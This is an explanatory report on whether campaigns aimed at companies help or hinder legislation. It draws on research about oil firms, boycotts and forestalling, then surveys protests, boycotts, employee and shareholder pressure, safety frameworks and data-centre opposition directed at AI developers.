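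The agreed rules would not apply until two years after the law enters into force, so the older system still governed gene-edited crops in December 2026. England, now outside the EU, opened a simpler approval route in November 2025. When the British government first consulted on that change in 2021, campaigners wrote to supermarkets asking them to refuse gene-edited food, according to Sustain's *Supermarkets urged to reject gene edited foods*.

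## Does pressure on companies help or hinder the passing of laws?

When British campaigners asked supermarkets to refuse gene-edited food, the government was still deciding how to regulate it. If the supermarkets had agreed, ministers might have concluded that shoppers wanted strict rules, or that the supermarkets' refusal had made such rules unnecessary. Researchers have found some evidence for both reactions. Most of the effects on public opinion are small, and the main studies did not measure whether a bill passed.

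### Oil companies under both kinds of pressure

In their study of American oil and gas companies, Hiatt and colleagues measured activism aimed at both legislators and companies. For each year, they counted the climate activists who testified at congressional hearings and the newspaper-reported climate protests against these companies. They then looked at what 748 listed companies did the following year.

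The internal practice they tracked was carbon dioxide injection. Conventional pumping recovers less than 30 percent of the oil in an average reservoir. Companies can extract more by forcing steam, chemicals or gas into the rock, and if they use carbon dioxide, it ends up stored underground. Eighty-two of the companies used such a method, and 43 used carbon dioxide at some point.

When activist testimony rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure typically varies, companies were 75 percent more likely to choose carbon dioxide over the other methods. A similar rise in protests against a company made it 3 percent more likely to join another climate association and 5 percent more likely to issue a press release defending its climate record. Most of the associations set no standards for their members.

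Hiatt and colleagues found that testimony did less to encourage injection when there were more protests. They had predicted the opposite, because a company facing pickets might be more eager to satisfy the activists who used official channels. They also found, as predicted, that testimony weakened the response to protests. They suggest that managers who face a public relations problem and a possible law at the same time divide their attention and deal with neither properly, but they had no data to test this.

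Among the companies studied, those that faced more protests spent more on lobbyists and political donations from 1999 to 2010, while testimony made no difference to this spending. If protests provoke lobbying, they could make a law harder to pass. But companies with more accidents and pollution complaints attracted more protests, and they may have lobbied to avoid hearings about those problems.

These results are easy to overstate. Carbon dioxide injection helps a company extract more oil, which the climate movement did not want. Most of the carbon dioxide that American companies injected in those years came from natural underground deposits, so putting it back did nothing to reduce emissions. The companies did give up some profit, since they reported in industry surveys that injection was profitable much less often than the alternatives.

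The figure for testimony is a particularly uncertain correlation. The number of activist witnesses in a given year is the same for every company, so the figure depends on comparing 29 years with one another. Hiatt and colleagues adjusted for oil prices, subsidies and which party controlled Congress, but they acknowledge that Congress might invite more activists when it is already unsure how to regulate. None of the hearings led to a law, so the study can't show what makes a law pass.

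Reid and Toffel found less difference between the two routes when they studied whether companies disclosed their climate strategies. Companies were more likely to disclose them after shareholders filed resolutions against them or others in their industry, and also when states threatened to regulate their industry or even a different one. Private pressure therefore led companies to do what campaigners asked, including companies that nobody had targeted. However, disclosure requires little of companies, so they had less reason to issue a press release instead.

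### Acting first to avoid a law

A company may adopt modest voluntary measures to reduce the demand for stricter law, a tactic called forestalling. In an article for Stanford GSB (2019), the political economist Neil Malhotra gives the example of stock exchanges, whose automatic halts to trading might prevent a new tax. Acting early can benefit a company even if a law passes anyway. Hiatt and colleagues describe how German carmakers invested heavily in catalytic converters, and governments then based their emission standard on converters rather than cleaner engines.

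Egorov and Harstad modeled the contest between a company, a regulator and a group of activists. When only the company and the regulator are involved, the regulator wants the company to stop a harmful practice, and the company wants to continue. But both would rather the company stopped voluntarily than have a formal rule, which means inspections and paperwork for both.

This leads to a standoff. The company would stop first, to avoid the paperwork, if the regulator were certain to act soon, but the regulator would wait if the company were certain to stop soon. Because neither can follow a predictable plan, each has some chance of acting in any given year, just high enough to make the other willing to wait.

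Suppose ending the practice is worth $10 million a year to the public, and enforcing a rule would cost the regulator $2 million a year. If the regulator waits a year, it gives up $8 million in net benefit. But if the company stops by itself, the regulator saves $2 million a year forever, which is worth $40 million today at an interest rate of 5 percent. Waiting is worthwhile if the company has at least a 20 percent chance of stopping that year, since 20 percent of $40 million is $8 million.

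Now suppose that stopping would cost the company $4 million a year and a rule would add $2 million a year in paperwork. By the same reasoning, the company is willing to wait as long as the chance of a rule is no more than 10 percent a year. Together the two chances come to 30 percent a year, so the practice continues for a little over three years on average and has a one in three chance of ending with a rule.

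If the company could not regulate itself, the regulator in this example would act at once. The possibility of voluntary action delays any limit by about three years, which is good for the company and bad for the activists. The delay is longer when rules are expensive to enforce. If enforcement cost $5 million a year instead of $2 million, the regulator would wait even if the company had only a 5 percent chance each year of stopping. The average delay would double to nearly seven years.

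The activists can respond with a boycott, which makes the company more likely to regulate itself when there is no regulator. When there is one, the boycott makes the regulator more likely to issue a rule but doesn't make the company more likely to stop. If the boycott costs the activists a tenth of what they would gain from ending the practice, the chance of a rule rises from 10 to 13.5 percent a year.

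So in this model a boycott helps bring about a law, while the company's ability to regulate itself delays one. The boycott result is less convincing. The regulator in the model doesn't care about boycotts, and acts more often during one only because activists would otherwise have no reason to keep putting resources into it. The model leaves out the possibility that real officials might act because a boycott attracts publicity or shows that voters are angry.

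The model's assumptions also favor voluntary action. It assumes that a company that regulates itself can never go back on its commitment, and that activists gain as much from this as from a rule. Brazil's soy traders and many of the companies that promised cage-free eggs did go back on their commitments. If a regulator stops work on a rule because of a promise that the company later withdraws, the public loses more than it would from a delay of a few years.

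Egorov and Harstad give examples of boycotts that ended differently. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup from 2000 to 2004 over its loans for logging and mining, and won a voluntary policy from the bank. Campaigners boycotted Nestlé for years over its marketing of infant formula and, in this account, got no credible voluntary action from the company. But several governments intervened, and in 2003 India effectively banned Nestlé from promoting breast-milk substitutes.

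### Do voluntary measures make voters want less regulation?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested forestalling by telling voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes and then asking them about government regulation. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less supportive of strict rules. Officials and activists have more influence over laws than most voters do, and one might have expected activists to be harder to satisfy.

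The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined the programme. In a 2017 version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported an effect only when nearly all companies joined. This makes sense, because people can see that a promise by one company leaves its competitors free to carry on as before.

Kim, Macey and Underhill, in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less sign that companies' pledges forestall laws. They ran two experiments with more than 2,800 participants, chosen to resemble the American population. In one, they told some participants about Coca-Cola's pledges to reduce plastic waste, then asked everyone about a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. Hearing about the pledges had no detectable effect on support for the law. It improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but did not make the company's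 arguments for or against the law more persuasive.

Kim and colleagues designed the other experiment to make people as easy to influence as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm opinions about them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this subject. Some participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these insecticides, and about praise for those efforts from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100.

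Two opposite reactions may explain why the change was so small. People who read about Walmart were more likely to think that the problem was already being solved, and people who thought so tended to want less regulation. But those who read about Walmart were also less likely to expect the company to oppose a law, and people who didn't expect it to tended to want more regulation.

Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide programme and found no effect among their participants as a whole. Among those who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than 2 points, so learning about such a programme may reduce support slightly.

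*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of corporate practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, in which companies' announcements sometimes increased, rather than reduced, support for a law requiring the same practice. The size of the effect depended on people's politics. Kim and colleagues describe earlier research in which pledges by individual companies moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. A conservative who distrusts environmental groups may be reassured when a large business accepts the change.

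The results are easier to reconcile if coverage is what matters. A pledge by one company can show that a change is affordable while leaving most of the problem unsolved. A pledge by a whole industry can make a law look unnecessary. But even industry-wide action hasn't always prevented laws. Five European governments announced their moratorium on genetically modified crops just after most big supermarkets had promised to avoid modified ingredients. (Successful forestalling is harder to find in the historical record, because it leaves behind no law and often no bill.)

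Small average effects could still matter in a close vote. Suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the US Senate and has 62. If an industry's pledge persuades three of those senators that the law is unnecessary, the bill fails, even though public opinion has hardly changed. Egorov and Harstad describe a model of Baron's in which a company concedes just enough to the government to ensure that any attempt at stricter regulation would end in deadlock.

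### How legislators react to a boycott

Legislators may lose interest in a problem if a boycott has already forced companies to change, because they like to take credit for solving problems and may then get less of it. Druckman and Valdes tested this idea on state legislators in the summer of 2016 (*How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, 2019).

They emailed 7,338 legislators in 48 states, and 663 responded, though about a hundred gave up early. About a quarter of the replies came from staff. Each respondent read an imaginary email from a constituent who wanted a minimum wage of $15 an hour. In one version, the constituent was writing as part of a campaign by the group Fight for $15 to contact state legislators. In another, the constituent planned to join the group's boycott of local businesses that paid less, but also asked the legislator for help. A third version, the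 baseline, mentioned only an unnamed group.

| Probability that an average respondent would | Lobbying email | Boycott email |
|---|---|---|
| Expect voters to give the legislature substantial credit for a higher wage | 89% | 73% |
| Expect voters to give interest groups substantial credit | 54% | 73% |
| Be likely to sponsor a bill | 20% | 15% |
| Be likely to reply to the constituent | 79% | 66% |

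As Druckman and Valdes expected, legislators thought they would get less credit after a boycott. They were also less likely to reply. The difference in sponsorship is weaker evidence, because a gap at least that large would appear about 12 percent of the time if the two emails worked equally well (p = .12).

Legislators who read about the boycott were somewhat more willing to sponsor a bill than those who read the baseline email, so the boycott did not deter them, though it seemed to help less than a lobbying campaign. The difference between the two campaigns was clearer in legislators' willingness to change position on the issue, which the lobbying email increased and the boycott email did not.

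Republicans and Democrats also reacted very differently, which the averages don't show. The probability that a Republican was very unlikely to sponsor a bill was 52 percent after the lobbying email and 80 percent after the boycott email. Democrats were slightly more likely to sponsor a bill after the boycott email (52 percent against 44 percent). This matters for campaigners who need votes from both parties, although very few Republicans were willing to sponsor a higher minimum wage in any case.

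Credit doesn't seem to explain these reactions, since legislators who expected more of it were hardly any more willing to act. Druckman and Valdes suggest that Republicans may have preferred to leave the matter to the market once a boycott was under way, while Democrats may have wanted to keep control of the details.

The wording of the emails may also have affected the results. The boycott email told legislators that the group considered pressure on businesses the most effective way to raise wages, which might have irritated them. A real boycott wouldn't necessarily come with that message. The experiment also covered only one issue, on which the parties already disagreed sharply, and it measured what legislators said they would do, not what they did.

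### When companies become allies

A company that has already changed its practices may want a law that makes its competitors do the same. Egorov and Harstad describe a model by Thomas Lyon and Stephen Salant in which activists plan for this by forcing a few companies to cut their emissions. Those companies then support regulation because it would impose the same costs on their competitors.

Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, similarly argues that a farming practice becomes easier to ban once large companies with no reputation for kindness to animals have condemned it. Most American state laws on cages came after the wave of company pledges began. But the same advocates often worked on both the pledges and the laws, and the public was turning against cages anyway, so it is hard to say how much the pledges contributed.

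Companies can also support regulation for commercial reasons, as DuPont did with CFCs and Philip Morris probably did with cigarettes. After Vermont passed its labelling law, food companies lobbied for a single, weaker national rule. A company that has made a concession has a reason to want the same rule for everyone, but it has no reason to want a strict rule unless its competitors would find that rule harder to meet.

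### Do radicals help moderates?

Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence that radical activists have on what moderate ones achieve. The idea comes from research on the American civil rights movement. The Congress of Racial Equality had the same goals as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, but observers thought it more radical because it confronted opponents directly. Radicals might help moderates by making moderate demands look reasonable, or by causing a crisis that the authorities settle by making a deal with the moderates. They might also hurt moderates by discrediting the whole movement.

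Businesses sometimes turn to moderate groups to avoid dealing with radical ones. When the Rainforest Action Network protested against the office supply chain Staples, the company tried to negotiate with the Environmental Defense Fund instead, according to Hiatt and colleagues.

*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* reports an online experiment about internet privacy. Some participants played companies that tracked internet users. Others played a cooperative campaign group, which could endorse only one company and protect it from attack, or a confrontational group, which threatened companies with a damaging hacking campaign. The more damage the confrontational group threatened, the more privacy protection the companies offered the cooperative one. How people felt about the groups made little difference. This suggests that the confrontational group strengthened the cooperative one by making an agreement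 with it more valuable, not by making it seem more likeable.

Participants who played the cooperative group also gave some of its money to the confrontational group so that it could threaten more damage. Real donors sometimes support both kinds of group. In 2013, the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund.

The experiment is about bargaining with companies, which can only give in to an attack or endure it. A legislature can also make the attack illegal, as Parliament and Congress did after the violent campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences. Violence is an extreme case, and peaceful protests may well have a different effect. Still, the finding that protests weakened oil companies' response to testimony is some evidence that the radical flank effect is unreliable even when activists stay within the law.

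### Comparing whole movements

Sentience Institute's *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* compares movements as different as the campaigns against slavery, abortion and the death penalty. The think tank, which studies how societies extend moral concern to more beings, scored each movement's success by changes in institutions, behaviour and public opinion, and estimated what share of its resources each movement put into each tactic. Movements that relied more on corporate campaigns and negotiations tended to be less successful. The antislavery and children's rights movements used these tactics very little, while the Fair Trade and anti-abortion movements used them more.

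This is weak evidence that corporate campaigns get in the way of laws. It covers only a handful of movements, and the scores are one researcher's impressions. The researcher scored 43 variables and tested many pairs of them for a relationship, without adjusting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one in twenty tests of unrelated variables would show a relationship by chance.

One reader also objected that the most successful movements were the oldest. Antislavery campaigners in the 1790s had few large consumer companies to target, so they could hardly have spent much on corporate campaigns. The researcher agreed and said the result had changed their views only a little. The antislavery movement did use another form of private pressure, boycotting sugar grown by enslaved people in the West Indies. The boycotts let British women, who could not vote, take part in the campaign,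 and Sentience Institute thinks the boycotts built momentum for the laws that followed.

Campaigners may also turn to companies because legislators have refused to act, as American activists did when new regulation slowed after the 1970s. Movements with little chance of winning a law would then run more corporate campaigns, so corporate campaigns would be associated with fewer new laws even if they didn't make laws harder to pass.

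## What have campaigns aimed at AI companies won?

Campaigners against advanced AI have also targeted companies while legislators held back, and most of their campaigns date from the past two years. No protest outside an AI company's offices has yet won what the protesters asked for. Customers, employees and watchdogs have won smaller concessions, but most of these last only as long as the company chooses to keep them.

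### Marches and hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and delivered a letter asking the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, then started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would halt frontier development if all the other major developers agreed to. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi said that activists put pressure on a company by "coming every day, by actually being annoying", rather than by holding one-day protests.

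Trazzi fasted for a week and Reichstadter for 30 days. The press covered both, but neither company responded, according to UnHerd (2026). In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined, and he said he thought so. That was close to what Trazzi had asked for, but Hassabis did not commit DeepMind to anything, and there is no evidence that the fast influenced his answer.

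Trazzi later organised marches with a group called Stop the AI Race. Futurism reported that he described the first, in March 2026, as the biggest AI safety protest in American history. A larger crowd turned out in July, according to *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026). The autumn rallies in San Francisco were much smaller, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

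| Date | Who and where | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Hunger strikers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Stop developing frontier AI, or promise to stop if competitors do | No response |
| March 2026 | Nearly 200 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | A public commitment to pause | No commitment |
| 11 July 2026 | Hundreds at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | End the race to build the most powerful AI | No commitment |
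| 17 September 2026 | About two dozen outside a software conference | The same | No commitment |
| 20 October 2026 | About two dozen at OpenAI, with rallies in 50 cities and on campuses | A freeze while Congress writes rules | No freeze |
| 19 November 2026 | More than 100 at Anthropic | A ban on recursive self-improvement | About four arrests |
| From 23 November 2026 | One hunger striker at Anthropic, joined at times by others | Any one of eight conditions | Still fasting on 2 December |

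These numbers are small beside the 28,000 people who retook the reactor site at Wyhl. The November protesters did not delay Anthropic's flotation either, the largest on record. Police arrested at least four more people that day at the Nasdaq exchange in New York. Wilkins (2026), in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*, describes different complaints there, about the exposure of workers' pensions to an AI crash and the military use of Anthropic's models.

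Many of the protesters wanted government action, which no company could give them. Irreplaceable, the group behind the October rallies, exists to win federal legislation. Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Ladish of the safety research group Palisade Research said at Anthropic in November that the next step was for governments to forbid the technology. Judged by whose decision the campaigners needed, these were largely public campaigns, although they took place outside company offices.

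The latest hunger striker, Elliot Callender, made demands of both Anthropic and governments. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists the eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. Anthropic could meet two of them, by printing a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, or by stopping AI development and spending at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. Governments could meet two more, by ratifying such a treaty or by using executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement. Neither Anthropic nor governments controlled the other four, which included a decline in Callender's health.

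The warning would be by far the easiest concession for Anthropic, which had already told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Callender said it would be "bad press" for Anthropic if the fast had to last 40 days or more, according to *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026). Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked about the protest for *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026). *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reported that the fast was continuing on its tenth day.

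The marchers came closest to success in September 2026, when Amodei endorsed slowing the AI race. Barmann (2026), in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, reported this two days before that month's march, so the march cannot have caused it. The marches in March and July might have contributed, but so might the letter that more than 1,100 AI company employees signed in July. In November, Amodei still opposed a general pause and wanted legislation to set the pace.

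### Boycotts of chatbots

Chatbots fit Baron's description of a good boycott target, because consumers can switch to a similar product in minutes. In February 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT began urging people to cancel ChatGPT. It first objected to a $25 million donation that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife made to a group supporting Donald Trump, and to immigration officials' use of OpenAI's technology.

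The boycott grew at the end of that month. The government had cut off Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal for classified work with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled the next day. The organisers soon claimed 1.5 million participants, including people who had only signed up or shared a message, compared with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users.

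Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans. The boycott probably helped, but hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google had also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and lawyers had publicly criticised the contract. The new wording is part of a contract, but only OpenAI and the Pentagon can enforce it.

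Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude, which briefly topped Apple's chart of free apps. Boycotters can punish a company for a particular decision this way, but moving subscriptions from one frontier developer to another doesn't slow AI development.

### Pressure from employees

The best-known staff campaign opposed Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the work, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

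Employees almost certainly caused that decision, since Google had defended the work until they objected. But the contract was small, so Google lost little revenue by giving it up, and other contractors, including Palantir, carried on the project. In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, which had lasted less than seven years, and no outsider could challenge the removal.

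Employees at Microsoft had a narrower success in 2025. They had protested for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military, and in August some of them occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired several of those involved. In September it cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Smith credited the newspaper's investigation, though the employees had kept attention on the issue. They had demanded an end to all the military contracts, most of which continued.

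Staff pressure may be more promising at companies whose employees already worry about AI. One online commenter made this case for holding the 2025 hunger strike at Anthropic, arguing that someone fasting at the entrance would start more debate inside. Some employees have resigned instead, which draws attention but removes a critic from internal meetings. KQED reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who publicly resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, joined the November protest outside the company.

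### What outside shareholders can do

Shareholders are filing more proposals about AI. The number at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double digits for the first time in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), but none of the proposals passed.

One of the better results came at Microsoft, where each share has one vote and no one person controls the company. In 2025, a proposal that Microsoft assess whether customers were misusing its AI and cloud services to violate human rights won more than 26 percent of the vote. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) reports that the proposal's backers held more than $300 million of Microsoft shares by October 2026, up from $80 million a year earlier. Shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December. Microsoft has also agreed to preserve shareholders' right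 to file proposals through 2027, whatever the Securities and Exchange Commission decides (Holloway, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*, 2026).

Amazon also gives each share one vote, but its shareholders rejected a proposal on AI practices in 2025 and one on workers' input on AI in 2026. Founders' voting control is therefore not the only obstacle, since most large investors in these companies have been unwilling to support such proposals.

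At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 percent of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. *Meta AGM Results* records 10.2 percent support in 2026 for a proposal for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI. If Zuckerberg voted against it, at least a quarter of the other votes were in favour. A proposal to give every share one vote won 26.5 percent, or about two-thirds of the votes that weren't his.

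Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of its votes in a similar way. In June 2026 all ten shareholder proposals failed, including several on AI. A proposal to give every share one vote won 31 percent. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support would have been 96 percent without the founders' special class of shares. Proposals on AI were much less popular. One requesting a report on Alphabet's use of outside data to train AI won 12.37 percent, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*.

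Anthropic's founders have even firmer control. Seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share carrying 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). All the other shareholders together could not outvote that share on those matters. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) explains that any four of the seven can decide how to cast its votes.

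The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. When the company set it up in 2023, the trust could choose one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they could put safety ahead of profit. But public shareholders do not choose the trustees, and control of the remaining board seats depends on the founders' share, so an investor could not win seats there as Engine No. 1 did at Exxon.

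Outside shareholders still have a few powers. If most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against its stated mission. Under Delaware law, shareholders who together own at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can sue if they think the directors have failed to balance the two. Such a suit would be hard to win, because the court would defer to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would approve their decision.

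Campaigners will have to wait even for an advisory shareholder vote. Under current rules, a shareholder must hold $25,000 of shares for a year before filing a proposal, or smaller amounts for longer. Someone who bought shares on Anthropic's first day of trading would have to wait until November 2027, and the SEC may have abolished the rule by then. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, so members of the public cannot file proposals there.

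### Safety frameworks and the Seoul promises

The companies' most important promises are about when they would stop developing or deploying a model. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each would define the risks it considered intolerable, and would not proceed with a model if it could not keep those risks below its limits. Protesters can claim little of the credit, because the British and South Korean governments negotiated these commitments, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks.

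Most of the leading American developers met the Seoul deadline, at least formally. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, pointed out in May 2025 that xAI had missed its own deadline. The company published the final version in August. The criticism may have sped up publication, though xAI never said so.

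Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published a safety report on it only weeks later. The campaign group PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office that June, and 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's letter in August accusing the company of breaking the AI safety commitments it made in Seoul. Google said it was keeping those commitments.

Other companies kept their frameworks but loosened them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In May 2025, it introduced the stricter protections that its policy required for a more capable model. But in February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally, saying that stopping alone would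 not help while competitors continued. Under the new version, it would consider a delay if it thought that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The March protesters were therefore asking Anthropic for a stronger version of a promise it had withdrawn a few weeks earlier.

The Midas Project has had a stronger basis for its complaints since January 2026, when California began requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The next month it accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework called for, which OpenAI denied. State officials can now enforce these frameworks, but a company can still rewrite its own. Monitoring can also draw legal demands from companies. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and other critics for documents during its lawsuit with Musk.

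### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, two developers gave outsiders unusually close access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

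OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

METR's staff are inside Anthropic at the company's invitation. They can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but they cannot order the company to stop training it. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, but those examiners work for the government.

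The marchers and hunger strikers had not asked for embedded evaluators. The arrangements came after months of protest and the employees' letter, so outside pressure may have made them more attractive to the companies. The companies may also have wanted to influence a future law, since Amodei proposed in November that Congress require evaluators inside the leading developers. The public record doesn't show whether they acted for these reasons or simply wanted better testing.

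### A concession that officials can enforce

OpenAI's critics won a firmer limit on the company by appealing to state officials. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed removing its business from the control of the nonprofit that founded it. Former employees, charities and academics urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, to intervene. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

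That October the attorneys general let a revised restructuring proceed on conditions. The nonprofit appoints the business's directors, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. Of the concessions compared here, this is the one that campaigners most clearly helped cause and that an outsider can enforce.

| | Google's weapons pledge, 2018 | Safety frameworks | Embedded evaluators, 2026 | OpenAI's restructuring terms, 2025 |
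|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can enforce it | Nobody outside Google | Mostly nobody, but California for large developers | The evaluators, only by publishing or leaving | Two attorneys general |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation and staff morale | Reputation, or a fine in California | Reputation | Legal action by a state |
| Coverage | One company | Most leading American developers | Two companies | One company |
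| How to undo it | Edit a web page, as Google did in 2025 | Publish a weaker version | End or renegotiate the agreement | Renegotiate with the states or win in court |
| Change in conduct | Google left Project Maven | More testing and safeguards, but no known long pause | Closer outside scrutiny | The nonprofit kept formal control |
| Campaign's role | Staff almost certainly caused it | Governments and the companies led | Unclear | Substantial, through state officials |

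The restructuring terms cover who governs OpenAI but don't limit how capable a model it may train. The safety committee that can stop a release is part of OpenAI's own nonprofit.

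## Can local opposition to data centres constrain AI developers?

AI developers train their models in data centres, which are buildings or campuses full of computers. To build one, a developer needs the agreement of several public bodies, and opponents can lobby each of them, although training a model does not itself require the neighbours' consent. The average new data centre uses enough electricity for about 54,000 homes, according to *Mapped* (Sergent, 2026).

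### Zoning, water, power and tax

Zoning rules set out what an owner may build on a piece of land. Many developers choose farmland, so a council or county board has to vote to rezone it. Some places allow data centres "by right", meaning without a vote. *Data Centers* (Urbano, 2026) reports that Prince William County, in the Northern Virginia area where the industry is most concentrated, moved to end by-right development in September 2026.

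Many data centres also need water for cooling, often from a city utility. A power company or grid operator has to connect them, and state regulators may have to approve the power contract. If a developer builds its own gas-fired power plant instead, it needs an air pollution permit and perhaps a pipeline.

The fourth decision is whether to grant tax relief, which legislators have become less eager to offer. Bernard (2026) found in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* that 32 percent of an earlier set of 308 data centre bills would have created or increased incentives, compared with 11 percent of 473 newer ones. Losing a tax break makes a project more expensive, but a refusal of zoning or power can end it at that site, just as a refused permit can stop a pipeline or nuclear plant.

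### How many projects have opponents stopped?

Local opposition stopped 16 American data centre projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) takes these figures from Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct. Local governments refused seven of the projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion.

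Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the research firm 10a Labs, reports larger totals because it also counts delays. It found 48 projects worth $156 billion blocked or stalled in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Its *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. The totals fell to 45 projects and $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

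Data Center Watch sells its full reports on political risk, so it benefits if that risk looks large. A delayed project may still open, and the dollar values are mostly planned spending. The totals also leave out projects that officials approved over protests, so they can't show how often opponents succeed.

Even taken at face value, the cancellations are small compared with the industry's plans. Industrial Info Resources' *As Data Center Construction Plans Soar, U.S. Electric Utilities Race to Serve* puts planned projects in North America at more than $5 trillion, so Relae's $64 billion is about 1.3 percent of the total. Sergent reports that 45, or 1.5 percent, of the more than 3,000 data centres on a list kept by the research firm Cleanview had been cancelled. Developers will never build many of the others either, for reasons unrelated to protest. Spending on data centre buildings, not counting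 the computers inside, reached an annual rate of $85 billion, 73 percent more than a year earlier (Downing, 2026, *Spending on U.S. data center buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace*).

### Saline Township refuses, then settles

In 2025 the developer Related Digital wanted to build a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle on farmland in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 2,000 residents. Local people worried about their wells, their electricity bills and the loss of farmland. In September the township board voted 4–1 against rezoning the land.

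Related Digital and the landowners sued two days later, arguing that Saline had violated a Michigan law that forbids townships to completely exclude a land use for which there is a demonstrated need. The township settled within weeks, letting the project go ahead in return for limits on the site and about $14 million for local fire departments, farmland preservation and other community projects.

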